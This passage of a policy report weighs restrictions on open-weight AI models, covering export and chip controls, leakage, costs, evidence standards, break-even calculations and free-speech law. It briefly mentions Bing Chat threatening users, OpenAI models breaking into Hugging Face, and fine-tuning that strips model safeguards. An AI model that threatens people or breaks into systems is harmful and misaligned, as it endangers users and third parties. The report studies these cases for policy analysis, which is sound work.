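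| Government procurement | Public agencies | Use in government | Nothing to evade, since private users are free to carry on |
| Ban on a named model | Everyone in the country | Open commercial use | Private use, or a modified copy with a new name |

A rule against publishing weights is potentially the most effective restriction, because it applies before anyone outside the company has a copy. Vetted access is much weaker if approved users receive the weights, because they can leak them, as happened with LLaMA. Early users who have only API access have no weights to leak.

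Once a model's weights are published, restrictions can mainly be applied at hosting sites and cloud services. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the companies providing access to models are often best placed to act. This is most plausible for a model as large as Kimi K3, which few people can run on their own machines. According to an essay in Lawfare, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order would affect law-abiding startups first. A criminal could still use a host in another country or run a small model on a home computer.

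Procurement rules are narrower. The Atlantic Council points out that the US government can refuse to buy particular AI products, or favor American ones, without barring private companies from running public weights. These rules protect an agency from a model that writes insecure code, but they don't stop anyone from misusing it.

### Where export controls can still work

Export controls require a government licence before someone sends certain goods or technology abroad. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had an immediate effect because Anthropic ran both models and could switch them off. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose this ability once they publish the weights, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints.

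Governments could restrict open weights before they are published. An article in Just Security warns that export controls would force developers to verify their customers, which would end open access. Developers can't check that everyone who downloads a public file has a licence, so an export licence for open weights is in practice a permit to publish. In the United States, such a permit could conflict with constitutional protection for speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include those protections anyway. An American rule of January 2025, which the government soon rescinded, avoided the problem by exempting published weights, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025).

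Governments can also act earlier, by restricting the computing power developers need to train models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and argues that Chinese developers couldn't keep up without American help. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* describes a US rule of November 2026 that caps the computing power Chinese companies can rent and requires licences for chips going to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. ChinaTalk estimates that the rental loophole supplied two-fifths of China's AI computing power.

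Chip controls can delay future open models, but they don't affect weights that are already public. They also slow harmless Chinese models along with dangerous ones. ChinaTalk's discussion raises the possibility that Chinese companies will rent machines near Washington instead of in Malaysia. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that restricting chips will permanently limit Chinese developers, because they learn to manage with weaker ones and a grey market supplies others. The 16-to-1 ratio suggests that Chinese developers are vulnerable to tighter controls, but so far that huge disadvantage has left them only about six months behind.

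Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so China's government is best placed to stop their publication. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export licences for the core technology of leading AI models, including their weights. The draft would cover a model if its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations, it had at least two trillion parameters, or it ranked in the world's top ten on one of several measures. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October was thought to have reached the first threshold, and only four had reached the second. GLM-5.3, which did so well on hacking tests, has 320 billion parameters. The draft would therefore cover a similar model only through the top-ten test, and it doesn't specify who would do the ranking.

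The draft also exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk notes that this gives companies a reason to release large models quickly, before the rules become final. Other governments would create the same incentive if they announced a restriction long before it took effect.

### Copies, substitutes and derivatives

Leakage is misuse that continues despite a restriction because people obtain the model anyway or use a substitute. Copies already on private machines are the simplest case, since nobody can recall them.

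Foreign releases are a larger problem for a restriction in one country. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order against Anthropic's models, and the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, according to another essay in Lawfare. Z.AI can't have built GLM-5.2 in response to the order, but it gave customers who had just lost Fable 5 a new, though weaker, model to switch to. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* considers the shutdown reckless but acknowledges that the new open models weren't shown to match Mythos and that an export control can buy time.

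An agreement between the main producing countries would reduce this kind of leakage. In July 2026, Uren (2026) observed in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the American and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to rein in open models. By his account, the American government wanted to protect investment in American models, while China's draft plan is partly about intellectual property. Governments with these aims might not restrict a dangerous model if it threatened neither country's industry. Other countries could also supply the models that these two restrict, and according to the peace research institute SIPRI, how far international export control standards apply to AI models is open to interpretation.

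Derivatives make it hard to define what a ban on Chinese models covers. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face that derive from Qwen, 2.6 times Meta's total, and says that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are also built on Chinese models. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. A ban that included derivatives would apply to American products, but if it left them out, light fine-tuning could be enough to evade it.

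A regulator with the weights of both models could probably recognize one as a lightly fine-tuned copy of the other, because light fine-tuning changes the weights only a little. Tracing a model trained on another model's answers would be much harder, because the two need not share any weights.

### The share of harm a restriction averts

A serious danger doesn't by itself justify a restriction, because the restriction may do little about it. The benefit is:

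harm averted = harm the release would add × share of that harm the restriction prevents

Suppose publishing one model would add $100 million of harm a year and publishing another would add $10 million. Foreign developers already offer a close substitute for the first, so restricting it would prevent only 2% of the harm, or $2 million a year. The second has no close substitute, so restricting it would prevent 60%, or $6 million a year. If each restriction costs legitimate users $4 million a year, only restricting the second model is worthwhile, even though publishing the first would do ten times as much harm.

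The share of harm that a restriction prevents depends on how widely the model leaks and how soon a substitute appears. Suppose criminals would have used a model for 12 months if it had not been restricted. A quarter of them get it through leaks, and a foreign developer publishes an equal model after four months. The restriction then prevents three-quarters of the harm for a third of the time, or 25% of the total. If the foreign model arrives after one month, the share drops to about 6%. If the foreign government also restricts such models and no substitute appears all year, the share rises to 75%.

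By this reasoning, an American ban on publishing the weights of American models would have done little about hacking in the summer of 2026, since GLM-5.3 came from Beijing. Preventing a small share of the harm can still be worthwhile when the harm is enormous. In the earlier biological example, a new model added 100 expected deaths a year, so a restriction that prevented 5% of them would save five lives a year on average.

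Time gained can also be more useful than calculated if defenders use it to fix their systems. There seem to be no public estimates of the share of harm averted by an actual restriction on open weights, so advocates have to argue from assumptions like these.

### Higher prices and less competition

The best-documented cost of restriction is financial. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two 2025 papers, by Demirer and colleagues and by Nagle and Yue, which found that open models cost 70–90% less to use than equally capable closed ones. At those rates, a company that spends $100,000 a year on an open model would pay about $333,000 to $1 million for a closed equivalent.

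Competition explains some of the difference. Any company with servers can offer an open model, and the Manhattan Institute says this pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Demirer and colleagues also found that the market shares of open and closed models on one marketplace moved with their relative prices and capabilities, which suggests that open models put pressure on the developers of closed ones. Customers who use only closed models may therefore benefit from open models too.

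The 70–90% figure probably overstates what a restriction would cost. It compares models by measured capability, and public benchmarks may overstate what open models can do. A rule against new releases would let companies keep the open models they already use, so the cost would start small and grow as those models aged. A ban on Chinese models alone would leave Amazon's Ergo and other American models available. But a rule that stopped cloud companies from hosting existing models would immediately raise costs for customers without their own hardware.

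To look for a wider economic effect, Björkegren measured how yields on long-term US government bonds moved from 15 trading days before each AI model release to 15 days after. The sample covered 47 releases between late 2022 and August 2025, 23 of them open. Yields typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about 0.1 around open ones. Investors may therefore expect open and closed models to have different economic consequences.

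In the theory behind the study, long-term interest rates rise if people expect either much greater wealth or a catastrophe, because both make saving less worthwhile. The rise around open releases therefore doesn't prove that open models make the economy grow faster. In some of Björkegren's tests, that rise was also hard to distinguish from the existing trend, and release dates may coincide with other news. He discloses an advisory role at a Microsoft institute, which is relevant because Microsoft has campaigned against restrictions.

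### Research that needs the weights

Some scientific work is impossible without a model's weights. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, set out which conclusions researchers can draw from each kind of model. Researchers can use a closed model to show that something is possible, or to get a suggested solution that someone can check independently. They can't use it to study the internal calculations that produce an answer, because they can't see those calculations.

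Between these extremes, closed models cause three difficulties for researchers. First, they change. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were tested on whether numbers were prime, their scores varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5. Second, a researcher can't tell whether an answer comes from the model itself or from hidden instructions, filters and search tools around it. Third, a closed service may withhold information that the research needs, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible answer in a study of medical diagnosis. Asking the model how confident it is doesn't reliably reveal this.

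Closed developers could solve some of these problems by keeping unchanged versions of their models available for years and giving researchers deeper access. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed developer that offered the necessary guarantees. The paper's second author works at EleutherAI, which publishes open models, but readers can check most of these arguments.

A ban on future releases wouldn't stop research on existing weights. Scientists could keep studying Kimi K3 for decades. But they would gradually lose the ability to examine models like the ones people were using, including for safety research. Vetted access could preserve some of that work if approved researchers received the weights, though this would create another way for the weights to leak.

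### Privacy and dependence on a few suppliers

Restrictions could also take away the privacy users get from running a model locally. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the professional uses for which open models remain important. The loss would depend on the rule. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines could continue under a ban on cloud hosting, but not under a ban on possessing the model.

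The harm from depending on a few suppliers is harder to estimate. At the G7 summit in June 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Anthropic received the June order in an unpublished letter, and that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions. Businesses that relied on either model had no warning and no public rule to consult.

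A company that has downloaded a model avoids that kind of interruption but still depends on somebody publishing the next one, and China's draft export rules show that the supply of new Chinese models isn't guaranteed either. Switching from an American service to Chinese weights therefore protects a company's current system better than its future upgrades.

### The letters of July 2026

Companies made many of these arguments in two open letters after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The startup accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed the first, dated 22 July. They argued that denying American startups access to models that are available abroad would raise the startups' costs and entrench established companies. They cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products.

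The survey shows that many startups use open models, but not how much a ban would hurt them. The Atlantic Council's account doesn't give the number of respondents or the survey method, and founders who felt strongly about the issue may have been more likely to reply. "Nearly half" covers open-weight models in general, so the figure doesn't show how many startups rely on Chinese models or how easily those startups could switch to others. Many startups may have chosen Chinese models partly for their licence terms. The Manhattan Institute reports that 81% of Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

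Larger companies published the second letter on 24 July. The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans* counted 25 signatories at launch, not including OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reported 235 by 2 August, including Amazon and OpenAI. The signatories conceded that open weights carry distinct risks, but argued that closed models can also fail or be misused, in ways that outsiders can't detect. They warned that premature restrictions would drive innovation overseas.

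Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open weights with the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. The comparison is more convincing as an argument about competition than about safety, because hidden behaviour is much harder to find in weights than in source code.

Most of the signatories stand to gain from open models. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers they run on, and startups want cheap models. A partner at a venture capital firm with investments in AI wrote the Atlantic Council article that defends their position. The arguments may still be right, but these interests are a reason to give the price studies more weight than the letters.

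Closed developers have the opposite interest, because they lose customers to cheap open models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in the most advanced models. Newcomer reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, denounced Ball's comments and what he called the "weaponization of regulatory uncertainty". OpenAI's position is unclear, because the company later appeared on the expanded list of signatories that Microsoft posted, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

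Anthropic didn't sign. According to Mishcon de Reya, Anthropic supports open models where the risks are limited, and wants tighter chip controls, action against large-scale copying of models, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful ones. The chip controls and the action against copying would hold back Anthropic's competitors. Mishcon de Reya says restricting access may favor large AI companies, but finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls Anthropic's statement ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If the industry is right, a policy of supporting only low-risk open models could soon exclude the best ones.

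The campaign seems to have had some effect. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* partly credits it with keeping open-weight models out of a government risk review, and says this went further than the campaign's aim of preventing a ban on Chinese models.

### Delays, tests and scheduled releases

A developer could sell access to a new model first and publish the weights some months later. Defenders would have time to study the model while the developer could still monitor users and correct faults. The right delay depends on the competition. Suppose Chinese open models are five months behind, and defenders need six months to prepare. Without an American release, defenders are exposed for one month. If an American developer publishes the weights after three months, defenders are exposed for three months. If the developer waits seven months, the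 release adds no exposure, but it does little for competition because people can already download something better.

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, wants American open-weight releases to be more regular. Leading AI companies have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let competitors cooperate on security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The institute proposes that any company claiming this protection should have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once they have passed independent risk evaluations. American open releases are now voluntary and irregular, which the institute considers a main reason developers build on Chinese models instead.

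The institute admits that such releases would have to meet conflicting requirements. The models must be strong enough to beat the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. The institute believes that some models would qualify, though the range is narrow. As the delay example shows, an American model that beats every open rival gives attackers new capabilities, while one that only equals them adds little risk but gives customers little reason to switch.

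The safety condition's value would depend on the tests. Evaluators would need to run something like OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, preferably with stated thresholds. They would also need the freedom to fail a model when its scheduled date arrived. Companies that didn't want the antitrust protection could stay out. The bargain wouldn't bind Chinese developers, but it could reduce American users' dependence on them without banning any model.

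Mandatory testing, as Anthropic proposes, would apply to developers who decline a voluntary bargain. The Just Security article recommends deciding model by model instead of imposing general export controls. This approach would leave most small models unrestricted, but a government would need a way to identify the exceptions before publication, and GLM-5.3 shows that size alone is not enough to identify them.

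## How much evidence should a restriction require

A government that decides model by model which weights developers may publish has to set an evidential standard (how much evidence is enough to stop a release) and a burden of proof (who must supply the evidence). The burden matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is for open weights, because the side that bears the burden then loses.

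### What each kind of evidence can establish

The evidence ranges from an expert's opinion to a crime that investigators have traced to a downloaded model. The table ranks it roughly from weakest to strongest as proof that publishing weights causes harm.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | How a harm could happen | How likely it is | Years ahead |
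| Benchmarks | The model has a relevant skill | Whether anyone could do harm with it | Before release |
| Worst-case tests | What the model can do without its safeguards | Whether anyone could do harm with it | Before release, if someone runs them |
| Human trials | How much the model helps a certain kind of person | Whether such people would try, and whether defences would stop them | Often after newer models are out |
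| Incidents | Someone has done harm with AI | Whether open weights made a difference | After the harm |
| Incidents traceable to openness | The harm depended on open weights | How often it will happen again | After the harm, if ever |

Expert judgement is available earliest but can be badly wrong. In the laboratory trial described earlier, biology experts and forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, with or without a language model.

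Benchmarks are firmer evidence, but they measure a model and not its effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before deployment don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. A worst-case test such as OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is more relevant to open weights, since it covers what people could do after removing the model's refusals, but it has the same gap. A human trial narrows the gap by measuring what people achieve with the model's help. But trials are slow, and developers had released stronger models by the time the laboratory trial's results appeared.

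The ranking has exceptions. For example, a large trial with a clear result would reveal more about the danger from novices than a single break-in by unidentified attackers using an unidentified model.

### Why the strongest evidence comes too late

There is already evidence tracing harm to open weights for child sexual abuse material. Thorn found that offenders' most popular tools were modified versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. For hacking, the best-documented incidents involved closed models. There seem to be no confirmed biological attacks involving either kind of model. A government that waited for incidents traced to open weights in each field would therefore act first on the most common harms and last on biological weapons, which could kill the most people.

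Waiting for evidence of harm before restricting a model is reasonable when the harm is common and each case is small. If a new model makes invoice fraud easier, a government can learn from the first hundred cases, which do little damage compared with the next hundred thousand. With an engineered pandemic, the first case could cause most of the damage.

Waiting for more evidence is riskier with open weights, because a publication ban imposed after an attack would only affect later models. Weak monitoring also makes open models attractive to criminals and makes it harder to prove that criminals used them.

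As with biological attacks, the absence of past disasters is weak evidence that a rare one won't happen. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't say which mistake is worse.

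Closed developers can partly avoid the dilemma. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. A closed developer can relax such safeguards later if the fear proves unfounded. The developer of an open model can only delay or stage the release.

### Who should have to prove what

One response to the dilemma is to put the burden of proof on those who want a restriction. Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that research was "insufficient to effectively characterize the marginal risk" of open models for several kinds of misuse. Two of them, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024). According to Casper and colleagues, the book argues more generally against the precautionary principle (the idea that governments shouldn't wait for proof before guarding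 against grave harm) and advises governments not to act on speculative estimates of future AI risks. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody has past data to calibrate such estimates.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar principle to legislation, arguing that governments should have strong evidence of the risks if they pursue "highly committal policy". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also appealed to empirical evidence that year when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models. But the expert report he then commissioned, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), takes a broader view of evidence, accepting historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harm.

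A good reason for a demanding standard is that some past alarms about AI were premature, such as OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 in 2019. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic study of irreversible technologies, considers the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in "giant AI experiments" premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. But the study appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and a few false alarms about weaker models don't show that an alarm about a much stronger one is false.

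The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that restricting open models is currently a greater risk than the models themselves, because restrictions would harm innovation and liberty. Its article is weak on security and wrongly blames Claude for the attack on Hugging Face. Its argument about liberty still deserves some weight, since studies of prices don't measure liberty.

Casper and colleagues object that a high standard of evidence favours inaction, because the evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the causes. Some effects are also much harder to measure than others, and industry pays for a lot of the research. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* omitted company affiliations for five of its 17 authors, including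 a vice president at Meta.

The paper compares calls for more evidence about AI with the tactics of tobacco companies. It quotes S. J. Green, who helped British American Tobacco delay action on smoking and later regretted it. He called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The comparison with the tobacco industry is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it isn't exact. By the mid-1960s researchers had strong evidence that smoking was killing people, and the tobacco companies disputed it. Nobody has comparable evidence linking open models to mass casualties, so a company that asks for some isn't necessarily denying anything. Companies also have commercial reasons both to support restrictions and to oppose them.

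The paper's more useful contribution to policy is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, and process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, none fully required independent risk assessments.

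The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. A ban on publishing weights is both substantive and highly committal, so both sides would ask for more evidence for a ban than for a reporting requirement. Bommasani and colleagues also support incident reporting and suggest a registry of capable models.

However, process rules aren't always mild for open models. One of the 15 measures would have developers monitor how people use their systems and report on it periodically. A closed developer could do this from its own records, but an open developer can't see most of the use. A strict version of the rule would therefore amount to a ban on open release, without anyone having to prove that the release was dangerous.

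*Beyond the Binary* instead puts the burden of proof on developers, who would open their models only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate the risks. Governments treat medicines roughly this way, but not books. The proposal has tiers, so developers of weak models would have less to prove. The developer of a very capable model could find the burden impossible to meet, because no known safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning. The developer would then have to show that the model adds little to what people can already download, or that defences outside the model are good enough.

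### Fixing the trigger in advance

Governments can avoid part of this dispute by deciding how they will respond before the evidence arrives. Bommasani and colleagues propose a "blueprint" that would assign policy responses to possible conditions, such as a particular model capability or a demonstrated harm. People who disagree about how soon a model will gain a dangerous capability may still agree on how to respond when one does.

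Transformer points out that this closely resembles the "if-then commitments" that Holden Karnofsky, METR and others had developed, which require certain protections to be in place if a model has a certain capability. One of Karnofsky's examples is a model that could replace an expert adviser on producing chemical or biological weapons. Such a model probably shouldn't be freely available, at least with current defences. A rule like this lets the government act before anyone is hurt, provided someone has measured the capability.

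Open-weight models need thresholds of their own, and Tse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet articulated any. They propose weighing four factors: the settings in which people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after fine-tuning, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the combined risk from the first three exceeds what society can withstand. An open model would therefore cross it with less capability than a closed one. The same model might be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable later, for example once DNA suppliers check every order for dangerous sequences.

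This is sensible, but Tse and colleagues want developers to combine the factors through a "holistic judgment" and give no numbers for doing so. A trigger that depends on a judgment made at the time of release loses much of the advantage of deciding in advance, because a developer with a launch date to meet can conclude that society is resilient enough. METR similarly complained that OpenAI kept its thresholds secret in the gpt-oss study. A binding threshold needs a named test, a score that triggers a stated response, and someone other than the developer to run the test.

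### The break-even probability

A simple calculation shows how likely a harm has to be before a restriction is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that publishing a model leads to a certain harm, H the size of that harm, f the share of it that a restriction would prevent, and B the value of the benefits people would lose. The restriction is worthwhile if:

p × H × f > B

The break-even probability, p*, is therefore:

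p* = B / (f × H)

As an invented example, suppose that restricting a model would cost $2 billion in lost benefits and that the harm would be $1 trillion. If leaks and foreign substitutes mean that the restriction prevents only 20% of the harm, the break-even probability of harm, p*, is 1%. If it prevents 80%, p* is 0.25%.

So a government can justify restricting a model even if it thinks a disaster is unlikely. If it restricted a hundred models, each with a 1.5% chance of causing the disaster, probably only one or two would have caused it, but the policy would still be justified. A less effective restriction needs a higher probability of harm to justify it, so evidence about effectiveness (f) is as important as evidence about the probability of harm (p). Evidence about f is also easier to get, since researchers can study leaks and substitutes without waiting for a disaster.

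Different harms require different standards of evidence. If the harm in the example were $10 billion instead of $1 trillion, a restriction that prevented 20% of it would break even only if the harm were certain.

The formula can also be abused. If someone imagines a harm of $1 quadrillion, the break-even probability at 20% effectiveness falls to 0.001%. No test can distinguish a probability that small from zero, so a frightening enough story could justify almost any restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to uncalibrated probabilities is most convincing here. A threshold based on a measured capability offers some protection, because the case for restriction then includes at least one claim that testing could disprove.

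Evidence well short of proof can raise the estimated probability of danger above the break-even point. Suppose a regulator thinks a model has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous enough to cause the trillion-dollar harm. It orders a worst-case test that 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones would fail. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous rises to about 3.9%. If it passes, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If the break-even probability is 1%, the regulator should restrict a model that fails, even though that model is probably safe. The regulator could announce this rule before the test, which would make the test a threshold of the kind described above.

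The result still depends on the regulator's initial estimate. If that estimate had been 0.05%, the same failed test would have raised the probability only to 0.4%, which would justify a restriction that prevented 80% of the harm but not one that prevented 20%. Two experts who start with different estimates can therefore reason correctly from the same test result and still disagree about what to do.

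### Why waiting can be worth more than releasing

The break-even formula assumes that a government either allows a release or blocks it permanently, but it could also delay the release while someone tests the model. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyzes a similar choice about whether to develop wild land, where preserving the land leaves the option of building on it later but development is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher showed that someone who expects to learn more about the land's value should be more cautious about developing it than someone who ignores that possibility, even if neither is averse to risk. Economists call this extra value of keeping the land intact "quasi-option value".

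Publishing weights is irreversible in the same way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model would bring benefits worth 10 and has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, publishing it would also do harm worth 100. A test would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth. If the developer waits for the result, it publishes the model only if it is safe.

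value of releasing now = 10 − (5% × 100) = 5

value of waiting = 95% × 9 = 8.55

A permanent ban is worth 0, less than releasing the model immediately. A ban would be better than immediate release only if the chance of danger, p, were above 10%. Waiting for the test is better than immediate release whenever p is above about 1.1%, the point at which the value of releasing now, 10 − 100p, equals the value of waiting, 9 × (1 − p). The 5% risk is therefore too small to justify a ban but easily large enough to justify a test. In this example, the risk required to justify a temporary hold is about a ninth of the risk required to justify a ban.

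The advantage of waiting comes entirely from the test. If the developer waited, learned nothing and published anyway, it would lose a tenth of the benefit and still face the same risk, so the expected value would be only 4.

Arrow and Fisher's result does not justify caution in every case. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) concludes that the prospect of better information makes caution the right choice, whatever kind of information is expected, only under a restricted class of preferences. In other cases, the right choice depends on the decision-maker's values and on what they expect to learn.

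People also learn about a technology by using it. In the model in *Technology Speed Limits*, that learning comes with a risk of irreversible harm, while waiting is safer but delays the benefits. The paper recommends a limit on deployment that regulators adjust as they learn, and finds that this works whatever the company's preferences or way of learning. For an open model, regulators could begin with a few vetted testers and then allow wider API access. But some facts, such as what thousands of strangers will build from the weights, become clear only after the weights are published.

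### Bad tests, rivals and permanent restrictions

The waiting example assumes a perfect test, no competitors and a government that lifts the restriction as soon as the model passes. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time. Releasing immediately is still worth 5.

| Change to the example | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| None | 8.55 |
| The test misses 20% of dangerous models | 7.64 |
| The test wrongly fails 20% of safe models | 6.84 |
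| There is a 50% chance that a rival publishes an equal model | 6.28 |
| A rival is certain to publish an equal model | 4.00 |
| There is a 50% chance that the restriction stays after the model passes | 4.28 |
| The delay costs half of the benefit | 4.75 |

Waiting would still be better than immediate release if the test missed up to 78% of dangerous models or wrongly failed up to about 41% of safe ones, but not both. If it missed half of the dangerous models and wrongly failed a fifth of the safe ones, waiting would be worth only 4.57. Nobody knows these error rates for real tests, because researchers have no set of models already known to be dangerous or safe to check the tests against.

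The rows about rivals apply if a rival releases a model with the same benefits and dangers by the end of the test. Such a release has the same effect on the calculation as a test that misses a dangerous model, since the harm happens despite the wait. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a rival release is below 78%.

Developers can release too early because each expects the other to. Suppose two developers have equal models and each thinks the other is 90% likely to publish. Both will then publish immediately, for an expected value of 5, when waiting together would have given them 8.55. An agreement that made each confident that the other would wait would solve the problem in this example without changing the test or the technology. A developer that claims its rivals will publish anyway may be right, but it also has an interest in believing so.

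The case for waiting also depends on the restriction being lifted once the model passes. If there is more than about a 41% chance that it will stay in force, immediate release is better. Restrictions can remain after the reasons for them are gone, especially if companies profit from them. An expiry date would reduce this risk. The government could hold a model for, say, 90 days on modest evidence. The hold would then lapse unless the government produced stronger evidence, so the burden of proof would shift from the developer to the government.

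A slow test is also a problem because open models lose much of their value when better ones appear, often within months. In the example, waiting for the test stops being worthwhile once the delay removes more than 47% of the benefit.

### Free speech as a legal minimum

In the United States, the First Amendment might require more evidence than these calculations do. The relevant cases come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption software and treated posting it on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued because he wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in his favor. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get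 official permission before speaking) because officials had no firm deadline and courts had no adequate way to review their decisions. *Bernstein* is influential but not a binding precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code for a course he taught. In 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court accepted that national security could still justify regulation, but it repeated a Supreme Court requirement that the government show the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the regulation will alleviate them "in a direct and material way".

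These two requirements correspond closely to p and f in the break-even formula. If a court applied them to weights, the government would need evidence that the danger exists and that the restriction would reduce it. Foreign substitutes would then weaken an American ban legally as well as practically. The government couldn't make up for weak evidence simply by claiming that the possible harm is enormous, although the formula allows this.

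A "real" harm can be one that hasn't happened yet. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and it gave considerable weight to the government's predictions about how China might use Americans' data. Protection for code also has limits. In 2001 a third appeals court, the Second Circuit, agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because of what the program did when people ran it.

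No appeals court seems to have decided whether model weights are speech. The *Bernstein* panel stressed that it was not ruling that all software is expressive, and weights are a harder case than source code, which people write and read. A training process produces weights, and nobody can read through 2.8 trillion numbers. But researchers do learn from weights by analysing them with software, and publishing them is one way to share scientific results. A court could also protect a researcher who publishes weights to explain a finding but not a company that publishes them as a product.

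Chinese developers such as Moonshot have no First Amendment rights in Beijing, but a ban on their models could still be challenged because Americans have some right to receive publications from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. Courts have not decided whether that right covers model weights. They are much stricter about rules that target the ideas in a publication, so a ban based on a model's political answers would be harder to defend than one based on its ability to write exploits.

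Even a temporary hold for testing could count as a prior restraint if weights are speech. The *Bernstein* panel's objections suggest that a hold would be easier to defend if the government had a firm deadline for its decision and a judge could quickly review any refusal to allow release.

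## What governments have decided on the evidence

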